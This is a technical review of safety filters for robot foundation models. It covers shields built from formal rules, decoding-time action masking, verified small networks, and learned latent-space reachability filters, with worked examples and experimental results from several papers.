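Römer and colleagues' braking filter works because it never lets the arm start a motion it could not stop safely. A shield extends this idea to any safety rule an engineer can state precisely, including rules that depend on the past, such as "once the robot has left the bathroom, it must not go back in". Before the robot moves, a program takes the engineer's rule and a simplified model of the system and works out which actions in each state still leave a way to keep the rule.

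### Computing the allowed actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) developed shields for agents that learn by trial and error. Each shield is built from safety rules and an abstraction of the environment. A safety rule states that something bad never happens, so any breach shows up after a finite time. "The robot eventually reaches the sink" is not a safety rule, because no finite record of behaviour can show that it was broken. The abstraction describes, with finitely many states, how the environment may respond to each action. It can be very coarse, but it has to include every response that the real environment could produce.

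The program treats the two together as a game. In each turn the environment picks an observation $l$, as unhelpfully as the abstraction allows, and the system answers with an action $a$, which leads from state $g$ to $\delta(g,l,a)$. Starting from the set $F$ of states in which nothing bad has happened, the program repeatedly strikes out states from which the system could be forced to leave the set:

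$$W_0 = F, \qquad W_{i+1} = \{\,g \in W_i : \text{for every } l \text{ some } a \text{ gives } \delta(g,l,a) \in W_i\,\}.$$

When no more states can be removed, the remaining set $W$ is the winning region, and the shield allows exactly those actions that keep the system in $W$.

A four-state example shows why the repetition matters. Suppose a delivery robot can be in the corridor, on a ramp, in the kitchen or in a crash. From the corridor, it can take the ramp or a longer level route to the kitchen, where it can wait safely. The ramp is so smooth that the robot slides into the wall at the bottom whether it brakes or drives. A filter that looked only one step ahead would let the robot onto the ramp, because being on the ramp is not itself a crash. The program starts with the corridor, ramp and kitchen, and removes the ramp in the first round because both actions there end in a crash. In the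 second round, it keeps the corridor because the level route still leads to the kitchen. The shield therefore forbids the ramp while the robot is still in the corridor and can avoid the crash.

In Alshiekh and colleagues' example, a hot-water tank holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, outflow may be zero, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield blocks the controller from opening the valve above 93 litres, because at 94 litres the valve could add 6 litres before the controller was allowed to close it, which would fill the tank.

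### Restricting the choice or replacing it

A shield can give the policy a list of allowed actions to choose from, or it can let the policy choose freely and replace any choice that is not allowed. Alshiekh and colleagues call these preemptive and post-posed shielding. A preemptive shield leaves the choice to the policy, but the policy must be able to accept a list. A post-posed shield works with any finished policy, but its substitute may suit the task badly. As a compromise, they suggest having the policy rank its actions and the shield execute the highest-ranked one that is allowed. A VLA that outputs discrete actions already supplies this ranking because it gives every action a probability.

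The original shield ignores how likely each response is. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version that includes the probabilities. It assigns each action a risk,

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s'),$$

where $p_{\min}(s')$ is the probability of breaking the rule from $s'$ if the robot behaves as safely as possible from then on. The shield allows actions whose risk is below a threshold, or the least risky ones if none qualifies. A threshold of 5 per cent doesn't cap the risk of a whole run at 5 per cent, because the policy may take another 5 per cent risk at the next step. After 20 independent risks of that size, the chance of at least one breach is 64 per cent.

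Someone also has to write the model that the shield relies on. Pranger and Könighofer's software computes shields from within ordinary Python programs, but the user still has to describe the environment in a specialised modelling language and write a function that maps each observation to one of the model's states. The proof assumes that both are correct. Alshiekh and colleagues' guarantee likewise holds only while the world behaves as the abstraction permits. If an observation contradicts the abstraction, their construction counts the game as won and allows every action from then on, so the shield can stop protecting the robot just when the model has been shown to be wrong.

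### SafeDec: masking actions that would break a written rule

In *SafeDec*, Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to three large navigation policies that choose among discrete moves such as driving forward or turning. An engineer writes the rule in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on measured quantities over time. They tested rules such as "always stay out of these regions" and "stay out of region 2 until you have visited region 1". For each candidate action, SafeDec predicts the robot's next position and checks the resulting path against the rule. The hard version sets the score of a violating action to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. A softer version, robustness constrained decoding (RCD), measures the margin $r$ by which the path satisfies or violates the rule and adds $\beta e^{\alpha r}$ to the action's score, so a slightly unsafe action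 becomes less likely but stays possible. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) instead derives the smallest change to the policy's action probabilities that achieves a desired level of compliance.

Without SafeDec, the policies kept the rules in 71 to 84 per cent of simulated episodes. With hard masking they kept them in every episode, and task success fell by 1 to 10 percentage points. Kapoor and colleagues also tried a filter that replaced forbidden actions with a default, such as turning on the spot. This was equally safe but completed fewer tasks than masking in all nine combinations of policy and rule, by 0.5 to 5 points. The differences are small for 200 episodes each, but their consistency suggests that letting the policy choose the alternative helps. With RCD, the policies kept the rules in 83 to 96 per cent of episodes, and task success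 changed by between −6.5 and +1 points.

Kapoor and colleagues supplied the dynamics by hand, as a "unicycle" that moves in the direction it faces:

$$\dot x = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot y = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot\theta = \omega.$$

They also supplied the coordinates of the regions, and the robot needs to know its own position accurately. Compliance fell only slightly when they added random errors of about 5 per cent to each forward step and 3 per cent to each turn. Checking one step ahead was probably enough because the unicycle has no momentum. A robot that can always turn on the spot never gets trapped as it would on the ramp. A heavy robot moving fast would need to check further ahead.

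Kapoor and colleagues tested hard masking on SafeVLA, a policy trained by reinforcement learning with penalties for unsafe behaviour. The tests of AEGIS-style filters had not included a policy with extensive safety training. On rules about fragile and dangerous objects, masking cut SafeVLA's average safety cost from 0.205 to 0.015, while its success rate fell from 86.5 to 82.0 per cent. Safety training had evidently left violations that a written rule could remove. For Flare, a policy without this training, masking cut the cost only from 0.192 to 0.115, so the rule and the simple motion model did not capture everything the benchmark penalised.

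### Feasible-future decoding

Masking only the next action leaves out part of the calculation. To sample from the policy's own plans while keeping only those that end well, Bayes' rule requires

$$q(a) \;\propto\; \pi(a \mid \mathcal H)\;\Pr(\text{the rest goes well} \mid \mathcal H, a),$$

where $\mathcal H$ is everything observed so far. Hard masking sets the second factor to 1 for every action whose immediate result is acceptable. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, build feasible-future decoding around this missing factor. For the rest to go well, the robot must complete the task within a safety budget. Their full formula also weighs rewards and costs:

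$$q^{\star}(a \mid \mathcal H) \;\propto\; \pi(a \mid \mathcal H)\; e^{\beta R(a) - \lambda C(a)}\; Z(\mathcal H, a).$$

Here $R$ and $C$ are the action's immediate reward and cost. $Z$, the "feasible-future mass", averages over how the world may respond and what the policy may do next. When $\beta = \lambda = 0$, $Z$ is the probability of completing the task safely.

In the worked example, a policy gives four actions the probabilities 16/27, 8/27, 2/27 and 1/27. The first action breaks a rule at once. The second is harmless in itself but leaves no safe way to finish. $Z$ is 1/4 for the third and 1 for the fourth. The policy ranks the first action highest, and a one-step mask would select the second. The full formula makes the fourth action twice as likely as the third.

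Nguyen and colleagues call the second action a safe dead end. It differs from a losing state in a shield, from which no controller could guarantee safety. A safe dead end is relative to one policy, so another policy might still finish from there. The term also covers states where the robot is safe but stuck. If the ramp had a ledge where the robot could park but never leave, Alshiekh and colleagues' shield would allow the ramp, but $Z$ would be zero.

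Computing $Z$ exactly would require working through all possible futures, so the tested decoder, VICS-G, replaces $Z$ with a hand-designed score. The policies choose among 20 discrete actions.

1. The policy samples an action. A gate lets it through unless it repeats a move that has just failed or caused a collision, ends the task too early, or breaks an explicit prohibition.
2. If the gate stops the action, the decoder collects it together with the 12 likeliest actions. It normally drops any that are more than about 400 times less likely than the policy's favourite, and any that fail checks on safety and task progress.
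3. It scores the rest by $S(a) = \log \pi(a \mid \mathcal H) + \rho(a) + 0.1\,z(a)$. The term $\rho$ falls with recent costs, collisions and repetition, and $z$ stands in for the logarithm of $Z$.
4. The best-scoring action replaces the original if it passes a final check. Otherwise the original goes ahead.

The stand-in $z$ is a fixed number for each kind of movement (0.35 for turning, 0.20 for driving forward, −0.10 for reversing) minus penalties for repetition, so it doesn't predict where the robot will end up. If the robot has used an action once in its last five moves, $z$ normally drops by 2.4, which affects the ranking as much as cutting the action's probability by 21 per cent.

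### Results on Safety-CHORES

Nguyen and colleagues tested the decoder with two versions of SafeVLA, one trained only for the task and one also trained for safety. They used Safety-CHORES, a set of simulated household tasks in which the robot has to pick up, navigate to, or fetch an object, and hazardous events add to an episode's safety cost. Each cell below gives task success in per cent, then mean safety cost.

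| Task and training | Policy alone | Adapted RCD | VICS-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up, task only | 89.4 / 1.66 | 77.5 / 0.93 | 89.4 / 1.63 |
| Pick up, safety | 92.5 / 0.40 | 85.0 / 0.26 | 93.1 / 0.34 |
| Navigate, task only | 78.0 / 7.97 | 67.5 / 0.93 | 75.5 / 3.39 |
| Navigate, safety | 85.0 / 1.12 | 81.5 / 0.26 | 85.0 / 0.86 |
| Fetch, task only | 48.8 / 15.05 | 30.8 / 2.97 | 51.2 / 10.78 |
| Fetch, safety | 57.0 / 3.47 | 36.6 / 1.74 | 55.8 / 3.01 |

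VICS-G lowered the cost in all six settings, by between 2 and 58 per cent, and its success rate stayed within 2.5 points of that of the policy alone. RCD had much lower costs, partly because its episodes ended sooner. On fetching with the task-only policy, they lasted 96 steps on average instead of 134. Nguyen and colleagues highlight one navigation episode in which the policy alone kept driving forward against an obstacle and failed at a cost of 23. In the same episode, RCD gave up at a cost of 3, and VICS-G turned away and reached the apple at a cost of 11.

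The RCD column is weak evidence of how well SafeDec itself performs, because this adaptation predicts no positions and only penalises actions after recent trouble. It uses the same risk score as VICS-G but applies it at every step. VICS-G's higher success therefore probably comes mainly from its gate and candidate checks, which don't interfere with the policy unless they detect a possible problem.

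The evidence that $z$, the part that represents the future, helps is weak. Nguyen and colleagues tested the method with only the weight of $z$ set to zero. Restoring the term lowered the mean cost in four of six settings, but every confidence interval for the change in cost included zero, and success fell by 3 points in navigation with the task-only policy. They also tried real lookahead in a simulator that could replay a situation. At most once per episode, the decoder compared up to three actions by simulating four continuations of each. The share of fetch episodes completed at zero cost rose from 27.9 to 30.2 per cent, a gain of four episodes out of 172 that could easily be chance. With only four continuations each, an action with a 60 per cent chance of safe completion would come out ahead of one with a 30 per cent chance only about 71 per cent of the time.

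VICS-G has no explicit model of the dynamics. It relies on continuous updates on costs, collisions, visible objects and the distance to the target. The simulator supplies much of this information, which an engineer would have to reconstruct from sensors on a real robot. VICS-G also does not guarantee safety. Its gate reacts mostly to problems that have already begun, so it would let the delivery robot onto the ramp.

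### Verifying a small network behind the VLA

Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, obtain stronger assurances by changing the architecture. A VLA is far too large for existing tools to verify, so they let a tiny network choose the final action. It has two layers of 32 units and receives readings $s$ from a safety sensor, such as distances from a laser scanner, together with a short vector $z$ that the large model computes from images and language. Each safety rule has the form

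$$s \in \mathcal R \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the network does not choose an action forbidden in } \mathcal R, \quad \text{for every } z \in [-1,1]^{d}.$$

The rule has to hold for every $z$, so a hallucination in the large model cannot undermine it. Before deployment, a verifier searches for regions of the input space where the network satisfies all the rules. Inside those regions, the network's actions go straight to the robot. Elsewhere, a shield checks each action and replaces it if it breaks a rule.

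The shield eliminated violations in all the simulated environments. In indoor navigation with SmolVLA, a small open VLA, violations fell from 2.7 per cent to zero, but success also fell, from 80.1 to 68.2 per cent, even though the shield changed only about 1 per cent of actions. Success fell by much more than violations did, so the shield probably caused failures in many episodes that would have ended without a violation. With a custom-built controller in the same environment, success fell by less than 2 points. Corsi and colleagues also tested the shield on a real wheeled robot controlled by a language model rather than a VLA. The robot had no collisions in 18 episodes with the shield and collided in 28 per cent of episodes without it, with equal task success. In one failed episode, the position tracker gave a wrong location, but the robot still avoided obstacles because the shield used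 only the laser scanner.

The certificate is weaker than the word "verified" suggests. The verifier certified 91 per cent of the input space for the SmolVLA version, with a target of at most 0.5 per cent of that certified volume being wrong. But the indoor rules apply only when two or three neighbouring laser distances are all below 0.2 metres, and the maximum reading is 3 metres. If the volume covers all possible readings, as the definition implies, the rules apply to less than 1 per cent of it, so an error allowance of 0.5 per cent is large by comparison.

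Corsi and colleagues' indoor rules also contain no model of how one state leads to the next. The robot can turn left, turn right or drive forward, and an engineer sets the distances at which obstacles count as close. An obstacle close on one side rules out driving forward and turning toward that side. In a narrow dead-end passage, the rules therefore forbid all three actions, but they don't stop the robot from entering the passage. A shield computed from a transition model would have kept the robot from entering.

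### Where the abstract model runs out

As tested, all of these methods rely on a short list of actions. π0.5 has no such list because its commands are continuous numbers. Dividing the numbers into bins only partly helps. Seven numbers with 256 bins each give about $7 \times 10^{16}$ possible commands. A VLA that outputs the numbers one at a time may also choose the sideways motion before the forward motion that determines whether the command is safe. For continuous actions, engineers generally correct the whole command at once, as AEGIS does with its quadratic program. This correction requires much the same knowledge in another form. The safety layer in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) needs the robot's state, an equation for how commands change it, and an explicit formula for the constraint.

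Contact is harder to include. Suppose an engineer writes a shield for carrying a plate past a glass, and assumes in the abstraction that a held plate stays held until the gripper opens. If the plate is wet and slips, the guarantee no longer applies. The engineer could allow for slipping at any moment, but in the worst-case game the robot then loses from every state in which it holds a plate, so the shield forbids picking one up. Using probabilities would avoid this, but somebody would have to estimate the chance of slipping for each grip and plate. With cloth, the shape is also hard to describe in a manageable number of states, because the detail that matters may be a corner of a towel caught on the glass.

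The proof does not cover perception errors. If the translation function misses the glass, the shield looks up the allowed actions for a counter with no glass on it. Corsi and colleagues avoid this problem for walls and furniture by using sensors that measure distance directly, but they acknowledge that these sensors cannot support a rule like "do not put a glass cup near the edge of the table".

Shields are most convincing when the rules concern where a robot may go and in what order, and the robot can locate itself reliably. For more complex settings, Kapoor and colleagues propose replacing the hand-written motion model with a learned one, possibly a world model. Any proof would then apply to the learned model's predictions, so the proof's value for the real robot would depend on how accurate those predictions were.

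## Latent safety filters: learning the dynamics from camera images

If a robot lifts an open bag of sweets by its closed end, the sweets fall out. The spill is easy to recognise in a photograph, but there is no usable formula for it, because the state would have to include the shape of the bag and the position of every sweet, and the dynamics would have to describe how thin plastic folds. The robot can't prevent the spill by keeping its gripper away from the bag, because its task is to pick the bag up.

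A latent safety filter replaces the formula with a learned model. Engineers record a robot handling the bag, train a world model on the recordings, and label the images that show a spill. A program then works out which actions lead to a spill, using a calculation from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory.

### States that are safe now but bound to fail

A cart that rolls towards the edge of a table at 1 metre per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs $v^2/(2 \times 2) = 0.25$ metres to stop. At 0.2 metres from the edge, it has not fallen yet but can no longer avoid falling. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds all states from which failure is unavoidable.

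The engineer first chooses a margin function $\ell(s)$, which is negative exactly when the system has failed. For the cart, $\ell$ can be the distance $d$ to the edge. The value $V(s)$ is then the smallest margin the system will ever have from state $s$ onwards if it acts as safely as it can. The cart's safest option is to brake fully, which uses up $v^2/4$ metres, so

$$V(d,v) = d - \frac{v^2}{4}.$$

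When the cart is 0.2 metres from the edge and moving towards it at 1 metre per second, the margin is 0.2 but the value is −0.05, because even under full braking the cart would end up 5 centimetres past the edge.

Few systems have such a neat solution. In general, $V$ has to satisfy the safety Bellman equation,

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \max_{a} V(f(s,a))\Big\},$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows from action $a$. The maximum selects the action with the safest future. The minimum compares that future with the present margin, so a system that is failing now gets no credit for recovering later. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, which lets many good moments outweigh one bad one, whereas $V$ records the worst moment.

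Suppose the cart is 0.3 metres from the edge, where its value is 0.05. If it brakes for a tenth of a second, the value stays at 0.05. If it coasts instead, the value falls to −0.05 and the cart can no longer stop before the edge. A filter that checks the cart ten times a second therefore has to start braking now.

The states with $V \ge 0$ correspond to a shield's winning region, but they don't have to come from a finite list. $V$ can also serve as a control barrier function where the distance $d$ cannot. AEGIS could use distance because in its model the gripper can stop instantly. A moving cart needs time to stop, so close to the edge no braking command satisfies the barrier condition for $d$, but full braking always satisfies the condition for $V$ when $V \ge 0$.

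For a system with three state variables, a computer can solve the equation on a grid. With 100 points per variable, that takes a million grid points. The latent state of a world model has hundreds or thousands of variables, too many for a grid.

### The Latent Safety Filter

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) approximated the solution with reinforcement learning inside a world model. They applied this to a bag of Skittles on a table in four steps.

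1. They recorded 1,300 runs: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of lifts that spilled nothing and 150 of lifts that spilled sweets. A pretrained image encoder, DINOv2, turned each camera image into a latent state $z$. A second network learned to predict the next latent state from the last three and the robot's actions.
2. They marked the images in which sweets had fallen out, and trained a small classifier $\ell(z)$ to give negative scores to those images and positive scores to the rest.
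3. A reinforcement learning algorithm practised avoiding spills within the world model's predictions, so it needed no further real spills. It produced an estimate of $V(z)$ and a fallback policy that picks the safest action.
4. While the robot runs, the world model predicts the latent state $\hat z'$ that the proposed action would lead to. If $V(\hat z')$ is above a small threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback policy acts.

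The equation they solved in the third step has one addition, a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1:

$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(\hat z')\big]\Big\}.$$

The discount makes repeated updates converge to a single solution. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the outcomes the world model predicts, so the filter evaluates safety on average rather than in the worst case, as a classical shield does.

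This world model is separate from the policy. The filter needs the camera images and the proposed action, but not the policy's activations or any description of its goal, so it could protect a robot whose VLA runs on someone else's servers. The world model can also forecast the results of actions the policy would never choose, unlike a policy that predicts only its own future.

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and must steer around an obstacle. This problem is small enough to solve exactly on a grid. The filter classified 97.6 per cent of states correctly from images, compared with 98.0 per cent for a version that received the car's true position and heading. Its fallback policy kept the car safe from 240 of 250 difficult starting states, compared with 246 for the version with the true position and heading.

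In the next task, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. The arm was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks, so a rule about distance would not have worked. In one recorded run, the value turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, and they lay flat at step 28. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share of runs with a fallen block from 36 to 20 per cent and raised safe success from 64 to 80 per cent. With SQRL, an older method that estimates the risk of failure, 28 per cent of runs had a fallen block. A stricter threshold reduced this to 22 per cent, but the arm then failed to finish 70 per cent of the runs.

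For the test with real Skittles, the researchers deliberately trained a bad policy on demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed on the inside so that nothing fell out. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four, only one sweet fell. The filter did not make a well-trained policy spill more: it lost one sweet in 15 lifts both with and without the filter. The same filter stopped a human operator from jerking the bag upwards. Both policies were diffusion policies, much smaller than a VLA, but the filter would treat a VLA's commands in the same way.

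### LatentCBF: correcting the action instead of replacing it

The original filter can prevent a spill without getting the bag off the table, because at the last moment it gives full control to a fallback policy that doesn't account for the task. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) replaces this switch with a filter called LatentCBF, which keeps the corrected action as close as possible to the task policy's action. AEGIS makes the same kind of correction using geometry.

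It uses $Q(z,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ first and acting as safely as possible afterwards. An action is acceptable if

$$Q(z,a) - \epsilon \;\ge\; \lambda\,\Big(\max_{a'} Q(z,a') - \epsilon\Big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small allowance for errors and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.9$, an action may give up at most a tenth of the safety margin that the best action would preserve.

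The condition is useful only if $Q$ distinguishes safer actions from riskier ones well before a failure, which the original training did not achieve. The classifier had only learned to separate spills from everything else, so its score stayed near the maximum until just before a spill and then dropped sharply. The same would happen to the cart if its margin were +1 anywhere on the table and −1 beyond it. At 1 metre per second, its value would drop from +1 at 26 centimetres from the edge straight to −1 at 24 centimetres.

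Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues prove that a smoother margin leads to a smoother value. Let $L_\ell$ be the steepest slope of the margin, $L_V$ that of the value, and $L_f$ the largest factor by which one step of the dynamics can stretch the difference between two states. If $\gamma L_f < 1$, then

$$L_V \le L_\ell \cdot \max\left\{1,\; \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\right\}.$$

With $\gamma$ close to 1, the condition requires that small differences hardly grow. Toppling blocks violate it, since a slight push determines whether a block falls or rocks back. The theorem therefore gives a reason to use a smooth margin but guarantees little about the tasks people want these filters for.

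Adding a penalty to the classifier's training can make the margin smoother. The penalty pushes the margin's slope towards a fixed value at points on straight lines between safe and failed latent states, and it needs no extra labels. In a simulated driving task, it cut the margin's largest jump between consecutive steps by 86 per cent.

The other problem was that reinforcement learning had mostly covered the fallback policy's actions, so $Q$ was unreliable for the actions a task policy would propose. The researchers therefore took half of the training runs from the task policy. Without those runs, the robot moved erratically and spilled sweets in 20 per cent of trials in one test. Using them makes the filter less independent of the task policy. LatentCBF still needs no access to the policy's internals, but its developers have to run the policy during training, and a new policy may need a new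 filter.

They then compared the filters on a real arm controlled by a diffusion policy that did not always grasp the bag safely. Each figure is a percentage of 60 trials, 20 from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | No spill, bag not lifted | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0 | 38 |
| Switching to the fallback policy | 0 | 62 | 38 |
| Smooth correction without the slope penalty | 0 | 62 | 38 |
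| LatentCBF | 0 | 20 | 80 |

The switching filter prevented every spill, but the robot stalled each time instead. LatentCBF moved the gripper towards a safe grasp, and the policy then finished the lift. LatentCBF's stalls all came from one starting position, where its correction sometimes pushed the policy into states that were not in the training data, a problem AEGIS also caused.

The condition is no longer linear in the action, so the filter samples candidate actions instead of solving a quadratic program. It discards those that fail the condition and returns the remaining one closest to the proposal, or the fallback action if none passes. Scoring 7,600 candidates directly with $Q$ took 9.6 milliseconds. Predicting the next latent state took 115 milliseconds for only 30 candidates, and the graphics card ran out of memory with 50. Only the direct method would fit into the 20 milliseconds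 between two commands from π0.5.

### AnySafe: a photograph as the safety rule

Both filters use a fixed definition of failure. A household robot may have to keep crumbs away from a laptop today and sweep them to the same spot tomorrow, and training a new filter each time would be impractical. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user show the robot an image of the outcome to avoid.

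The world model encodes this image as a latent state $z_c$. A further network, the projector, maps $z_c$ and the current state $z$ into a space where similar failures lie close together, and the margin becomes

$$\ell(z; z_c) = -\,\mathrm{sim}(\tilde z, \tilde z_c),$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between the two projected vectors. A state counts as a failure when the similarity is high enough. Conformal prediction sets the cut-off from pairs of images that people have labelled as showing the same failure, so that the filter recognises a chosen share of such pairs. During training, random images from the recordings take turns as the forbidden outcome, and $V(z; z_c)$ learns to handle all of them.

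On the simulated car, a single AnySafe filter kept 92.4 per cent of runs safe across many different forbidden positions, compared with 90.8 per cent for a filter trained for one position. Removing the projector raised the share of unsafe states that the value function classified as safe from 8 to 48 per cent, because a general encoder can represent images as similar even when they differ in ways that matter for safety.

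Agrawal and colleagues also had an operator use a real robot arm holding a brush to sweep chocolates across a table. When they gave AnySafe an image of chocolates in a spot between two regions for which they had trained conventional filters, it treated the spot as off limits, while none of the conventional filters reacted. They had trained the projector on the positions of the objects, so AnySafe probably couldn't use a photograph of a wet table as a constraint. It also accepts only constraint images of the kind that the world model has seen.

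### Temperature and hidden contents

All these filters rely on the latent state to contain the information needed to tell safe from unsafe. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses two kitchen tasks in which an ordinary camera image lacks this information.

In the first, an arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and the filter had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. A filter with a thermal camera lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. A filter with only a colour camera failed to lift it in 17 of 20. The usual accuracy score would hardly have predicted this. A linear probe, a linear function fitted to read the safety label from the encoded colour image, was right 87 per cent of the time, mainly because most images were safe. The researchers therefore also estimated the mutual information between image and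 label, as a share of the total uncertainty about the label:

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}.$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the image, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. The colour image removed about 22 per cent of the uncertainty and the thermal image about 80 per cent.

In the second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera can show a spill after it happens, but not whether one is coming. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only world model gave a spill probability below 20 per cent for more than half of the action chunks that then caused a spill. With a touch sensor on the gripper, the model made this mistake once.

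Each task had a partial remedy that needed only the colour camera at run time. For the wax, the researchers trained the world model to reconstruct thermal images from colour ones. The new filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although its encoded images contained no more information about the temperature than the original filter's. It had apparently learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but not how to tell how hot the wax was. It also often intervened much earlier than necessary.

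For the rice-pouring task, the researchers used conformal prediction to lower the alarm threshold until the filter would let through about 12 per cent of spills. With a full bottle, the camera-only filter and the filter with touch then each allowed a spill in 14 per cent of trials. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the filter with touch allowed pouring in 60 per cent of trials and the camera-only filter in 18 per cent. Calibration had made the camera-only filter about as safe as the one with touch, but it also made the camera-only filter treat most empty bottles as full.

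### Measuring how many safe actions a latent state rules out

Sometimes the camera captures a hazard but the encoder discards it. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) observe in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that if an encoder gives a safe and an unsafe situation the same latent state, any filter that reads only this state and the proposed action must treat both alike. The filter will therefore be wrong about one of them. If it is calibrated to let few failures through, it will usually reject the action in both.

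To measure how often this happens, they sort recorded actions into cells, each containing similar latent states and similar actions. Let cell $j$ hold $a_j$ safe and $b_j$ unsafe actions. The overlap is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one unsafe action:

$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

Suppose three cells hold 50, 30 and 20 safe actions and 0, 1 and 10 unsafe ones, respectively. The overlap is 50 per cent. To block every unsafe action, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse every action in the second and third cells, including 50 of the 100 safe ones. The same reasoning proves that no such filter can do better than $D_0$.

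Mootz and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal and a randomly placed block stands in the way. They compared filters using three latent states: one from a world model trained without safety labels, one from a world model trained partly on those labels, and one from a small separate encoder trained only on the labels. They calibrated all three filters to accept about 2 per cent of unsafe actions. The table gives percentages. "Block hazards" are actions that are unsafe only because of the block, and the last column counts episodes in which the goal was reachable.

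| Latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 96–97 | 30 | 15 | 39 |
| World model with safety labels | 94–96 | 32 | 12 | 32 |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46 | 16 | 3 | 72 |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 per cent of the goals, but 37 per cent of all episodes ended against a wall and 11 per cent against the block. With the safety encoder, only 6 per cent ended against a wall and 1 per cent against the block.

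The researchers found the reason for the difference by building 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The ordinary world model gave the two scenes almost identical latent states, and its filter distinguished none of the pairs. The filter with the safety encoder got 86 per cent right. The block was in every image, but the ordinary world model was trained to predict its own next latent state, which it could do without representing the block.

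The figures for block hazards also show that conformal calibration can meet an overall limit while missing many hazards of one kind. The ordinary filter met its 2 per cent limit for accepting unsafe actions overall, but accepted 15 per cent of those that involved the block. It stayed within the limit by being strict about walls, whose position it could infer from the ball's coordinates. The filter was also calibrated on random pushes, so the limit may not hold for pushes chosen by a planner.

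The overlap is more useful for ranking encoders than as an absolute number, because it depends on how finely the latent states are grouped. Using 200 groups instead of 100 lowered it from about 45 to 37 per cent for the safety encoder. A trained classifier can also distinguish between states within a group, which is why the first filter refused 30 per cent of safe actions rather than 96 per cent. The comparison covers only one maze and one type of world model, whose encoder was trained together with the predictor. The Skittles filter may be less affected because its encoder was pretrained and frozen, so it could not learn to drop objects to make prediction easier. Even a perfect safety encoder could recover only what is in the image, so it could not recover the temperature of the wax.

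### When the world model predicts the wrong future

A filter can fail even when its latent state contains everything relevant, because the world model learned the dynamics from limited data. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy encountered this problem when they changed the sweets. Their filter coped with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer and more papery. The researchers suspect that the encoder recognised these as bags of sweets, but the predictor still predicted that they would move like Skittles bags.

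In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a car that never entered a forbidden region. When they used the model to predict a drive into the region, the prediction showed the car jumping to a safe place elsewhere. A value function trained on such predictions will rate the drive as harmless.

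Their filter, UNISafe, treats ignorance as a kind of failure. Alongside the world model, they train $K$ small networks to predict the next latent state, each as a probability distribution $p_k$. The uncertainty is

$$u = H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} p_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k),$$

where $H$ is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same wide spread, the two terms are equal and $u$ is zero, since the outcome is random but familiar. If each makes a confident prediction and the predictions differ, $u$ is large, which suggests that the training data contained nothing similar. The filter then uses the margin

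$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}, \qquad \kappa > 0,$$

which turns negative when the classifier reports a failure or when $u$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. Because this margin goes into the safety Bellman equation, the filter also avoids states from which the robot could no longer stay on familiar ground. If even the fallback action is too uncertain, the robot halts and asks for help.

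Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Over 1,000 starting positions, the unfiltered policy failed in 41 per cent of runs, the original latent filter in 30 per cent and UNISafe in 20 per cent. UNISafe overrode 38 per cent of the actions and left 8 per cent of runs unfinished, compared with 7 per cent and 1 per cent for the original filter. A variant that measured the plain variance between the networks' predictions failed slightly less often, in 18 per cent of runs, but left 28 per cent unfinished. On a real arm playing Jenga, the researchers replayed 50 recordings in which the tower had collapsed, and the tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the original filter.

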